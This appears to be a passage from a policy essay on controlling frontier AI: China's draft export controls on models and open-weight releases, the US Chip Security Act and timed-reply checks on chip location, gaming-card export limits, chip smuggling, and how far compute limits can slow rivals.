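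A top-ten test keeps up with progress without anyone revising a number, and controls no longer apply to a model once enough others overtake it. But the result depends on which ranking officials use. Results under the draft's thresholds for agents would similarly depend on the tasks tested. One threshold covers an agent that can split a job into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the steps. An agent could meet that threshold on simple office work and miss it on software engineering.

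The proposed controls would not cover most small models distilled from the listed ones. A 32-billion-parameter model is far below the limits on size and computation and is unlikely to rank in the top ten. The ministry also treats lightweight models that run on a user's own device as outside the controls.

The draft controls also exclude access through an API, app or website, even when the underlying model is restricted. They cover transfers of ownership, licences to use the technology abroad, and the installation of unpublished restricted models on foreign servers. The US Commerce Department's June order did nearly the opposite by closing access to models whose weights stayed under American control.

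The case of Manus, an AI agent developed in China, helps explain these priorities. The company behind it moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials had to use a foreign investment review to block the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. With the new list, companies would know in advance which technologies they can't sell without permission.

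### Published models and the interim registration

The draft does not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. K3 is therefore exempt despite its size, as is DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which also has more than 2 trillion parameters, is not exempt because it is a closed model.

The exemption does not clearly cover publishing a new model. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests it regards a first release as an export that needs some kind of approval. Since 16 October, companies have also had to register certain transfers abroad while the ministry prepares the final rules. On 22 October, an account linked to Chinese state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop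 its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

If companies must register before each release, Beijing will be able to check models before their weights are published, which is the only time it can still keep them in the country. US rules never included such a check, because they left American developers free to publish. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and by early December the ministries did not appear to have issued a final list. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

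### If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing

By Raschka's figures, the best open-weight model on 3 December was 93 days behind the public frontier, and the best American one was 177 days behind. As a rough estimate, people who depend on published weights would have been up to 84 days further behind without K3.1 Pro and other Chinese models of similar strength. The difference could be smaller if a company in a third country had a better model than Ergo. It could also grow over time, since some Western developers use Chinese models as teachers.

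Sequoia expects products built on already downloaded models to fall behind gradually, because their developers count on a stronger Qwen, Kimi or DeepSeek every few months. Developers of small models could no longer use the newest Chinese models for on-policy distillation and would have to go back to buying written answers. Models for gaming cards might then improve more slowly, even if nobody restricted small models directly.

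Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that China's commerce ministry has led closed-door talks since June on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. The options discussed ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Companies warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and lose them users abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Moonshot, which ran out of computing capacity in three days, would have had particular reason to object.

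Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not decided whether to restrict them. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source and for AI to be secure and controllable. Some observers took the call for open source as a final decision, but Chinese policy has long insisted on both aims even where they conflict.

So far the releases have continued. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights almost three weeks after the interim registration began, and the two registrations announced in October were for open release. But if officials turned down a strong model before its developer had announced it, people outside China might never find out.

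## Location checks and export limits on chips

Nobody can take back published weights, but a government can try to control the machines that run them. Copying a weights file costs almost nothing, whereas only a few companies can make advanced chips, which must be physically shipped. The United States already restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have extended licensing requirements to most of the world. In December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law that would require exporters to show that chips sold abroad had not ended up in China.

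### Timing a chip's reply

One way to do this is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message. The chip needs a secret key that its owner can't read, and Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already have one for confidential computing. The check then works as follows:

1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
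3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the round trip took.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because indirect cable routes and network equipment add delay, which can only make it look further away than it is. A smuggler could put a computer next to the landmark server to answer on the chip's behalf, but without the key that computer would have to forward each random number to the chip and wait for the answer. The number is new every time, so the chip can't compute its answers in advance.

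Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, faster than signals in ordinary fibre. A cautious inspector would use that speed, which raises the distance limit for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km.

Whether the check is precise enough depends on where the server is. Hainan, the part of mainland China nearest to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China even if the signal travels at the speed of light. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a chip there would have to reply to a local server within about 1.4 milliseconds, which an honest owner with an ordinary connection might not manage. The inspector can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply, or use several servers and see where their circles overlap.

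The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key, since a computer in Singapore could then sign replies on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. An owner can also disconnect the chip from the network. The missing reply would be suspicious, but an inspector could not tell where the chip had gone, and the chip would keep working.

A location check also doesn't reveal who is using the chip. A Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia leaves the chips at the location listed in their export papers. IANS' *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspicious customers to the Commerce Department. The November rule on foreign data centres deals with part of the same problem.

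### The Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to its own *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The bill tracker wtfvote.us lists the vote as 42 to 0 in *Chip Security Act*, but Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote.

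In June, the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether the chip had been diverted to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to another country that Commerce named.

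A timed reply to a landmark server is one permitted mechanism. Commerce could instead accept periodic inspections, or regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. An American company making such a statement would have to show that it had kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could also approve other methods and set different requirements for different regions. If a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's location, the final rule could require someone to report this to BIS.

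The text would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch that disables a chip outside its permitted area, or any physical change to the hardware. Leaving these out makes the requirement cheaper and quicker to introduce, and would give foreign customers less reason to fear that Washington could switch off their computers. But a smuggled chip would keep running even after a location check detected it. The main benefit would be earlier warning, so that investigators could cut off the buyer or reseller before the next shipment.

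Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the March version for allowing periodic inspections without requiring surprise ones, which gives a dishonest owner time to bring missing chips back or hide extra ones. This is a good objection for a site that relies on inspections alone. Rehman also notes that the original bill gave Commerce 180 days instead of a year. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because the assessment would be due two years after the law passes and Commerce would then have up to two more years to act on it.

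By December the leaders of both chambers supported the bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. The next day The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. It was not yet law, and the final wording may differ from Huizenga's June text. If it becomes law in December with the same deadline, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

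### Nvidia's public and private positions

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had been more positive in private. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him describing the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

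In December 2025 Nvidia announced similar software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. A smuggler, unlike a customer tracking its own chips, has a reason to deceive the software. Neither Nvidia nor the government appears to have published a trial against someone trying to cheat, which would be the most useful evidence on whether the association is right to call the checks untested.

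In *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, Perlo (2026) describes support from other companies, which track international shipments of sensitive technology and might gain business from the bill.

### Data-centre chips and gaming cards

The bill's location checks would apply only to chips "designed or marketed" for data centres. Existing export limits go a little further. The United States has restricted sales of the RTX 4090 gaming card to China since 2023, and also restricts its successor, the RTX 5090. The main test multiplies a chip's speed by the precision at which it calculates:

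score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The RTX 4090 performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of about 5,300. The threshold for gaming cards is 4,800.

This score does not include memory, though. Nvidia responded to the 2023 limit with the RTX 4090 D, a version for China with about a tenth fewer processing units but the same 24 GB of memory, so it can hold the same models as the restricted card. It also generates single answers at nearly the same speed, because memory speed is usually the limit.

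Huizenga's text excludes gaming cards and ordinary processors, so if Axel Labs had built its machine abroad, neither the gaming card nor the server processor would have needed a location check. Congress could extend the requirement to gaming cards, but that would mean tracking a mass-market product that owners can disconnect from the internet and still use.

### Smuggling and the limits on sales to China

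Evidence of smuggling has helped the bill. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the American server company Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Prosecutors have also investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that denies wrongdoing. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced.

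These cases make it likely that diversion is a real problem, but they don't show how many chips are involved. A location requirement on new exports also wouldn't help locate chips already in China, unless Commerce managed to apply it to them later.

Faisal reports that in early December Washington still allowed Nvidia's H200, a generation older than Blackwell, into China case by case. The defence bill also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips as capable as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which targets chipmaking equipment. The year before, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed a similar measure from that year's defence bill.

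### Why total computing power still matters

Someone with free model weights still needs far more than one PC to serve millions of people, run thousands of agents or train the next model. Even Moonshot ran out of capacity for Kimi K3 within days.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether a laboratory competing at the frontier with a tenth of its rivals' computing power can make up the difference by using it more efficiently, and finds problems with all three ways it considers. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined.

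A poorer laboratory could invent better methods, but the richer one also has strong researchers and can run more experiments to learn which methods work at scale. The poorer laboratory could copy the richer one's methods, but this takes time, and the richer one can copy its methods too. Distillation helps the poorer laboratory most. Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation cuts the computing power needed by several times, but probably less than ten, across a broad range of abilities, and by much more on narrow ones such as school mathematics. It calls the evidence patchy. It also expects leading companies to increasingly use their own models to speed up research, which would favour whoever can run the most copies.

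The essay is about who can lead, so it is consistent with the short lags described in the previous section. A laboratory can stay a few months behind the leader on general tests and still be unable to overtake it or serve as many customers.

Comparing a home machine with a data centre shows the difference in scale. The home machine is Axel Labs' server with one RTX 4090, which writes 43 tokens per second. The data centre has 100,000 chips, each running the same model at 1,000 tokens per second by serving many users at once. For training, the comparison assumes a peak of 165 trillion operations per second for the card and 1,000 trillion for each data-centre chip, with both achieving 40% of their peak in practice. The data-centre figures are round assumptions. Both machines are assumed to run all day.

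| Job | One gaming card | 100,000-chip data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written in a day | 3.7 million | 8.6 trillion |
| Agents writing 43 tokens per second at once | 1 | 2.3 million |
| Computation for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training (3.3 × 10²⁴ operations) | 1,600 years | 23 hours |
| Computation for a model at the old US threshold (10²⁶ operations) | 48,000 years | 29 days |

The training times for one card are hypothetical, because it lacks the memory to train models that large. Halving the data centre's speed would double its times but change little else.

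Long tasks can also occupy a home machine for days or weeks. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Axel Labs' machine would take almost two days to read that many tokens and 27 days to write them. An attempt involves both reading and writing, so it would take somewhere between the two if the machine's model needed as many tokens as K3. Ten attempts, one after another, could take from a few weeks to nine months, while a data centre could run all ten at the same time.

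Chip limits do much less to prevent distillation than to prevent the training of frontier models. At the same assumed speed, 100 data-centre chips could do the 2.4 × 10²¹ operations estimated earlier for a 32-billion-parameter student in about 17 hours. A company could rent or smuggle 100 chips far more easily than the tens of thousands it needs for a frontier model.

### When one copy is enough

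Some harms don't require many copies of a model. If a model gives accurate advice on making a dangerous pathogen, 10,000 tokens may be enough, and a home machine can generate that many in less than four minutes. Reducing China's supply of data-centre chips doesn't prevent this, nor does it stop a criminal who needs only one working attack on a hospital and can wait several weeks for it.

The computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance also falls over time. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that it halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months cuts the requirement by almost two thirds each year.

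At that rate, a laboratory with a tenth of the computing power could train a model of today's standard after about 27 months, or between 17 and 47 months across the full range. Chip limits can therefore delay a specific ability for a few years at most, unless the limits keep getting tighter. The follower would not necessarily catch up, because better methods help the leader as well.

The study measured how well models predict text, not how well they work as agents, and its data end before reasoning models appeared. It also concerns the cost of training, while a home user mainly needs a model that fits in memory. Epoch AI found that models running on one gaming card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months in 2025, which is a better guide to what that user can run. Once a model with a dangerous ability runs on such a card, limits on data-centre chips can't contain that ability.

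Chip controls can therefore partly replace weight controls when the harm depends on quantity. They can slow a rival state that wants to train a frontier model, automate its research or run millions of agents against other countries' networks. But they have to be strict to prevent even moderately large operations. Under the table's assumptions, 100,000 agents writing at 43 tokens per second each would need only about 4,300 data-centre chips, which a few large smuggled shipments could supply. China can also make more of its own chips. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less certain about later years.

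For a harm that one patient person can cause with one copy, chip controls are no substitute for keeping the weights unpublished.
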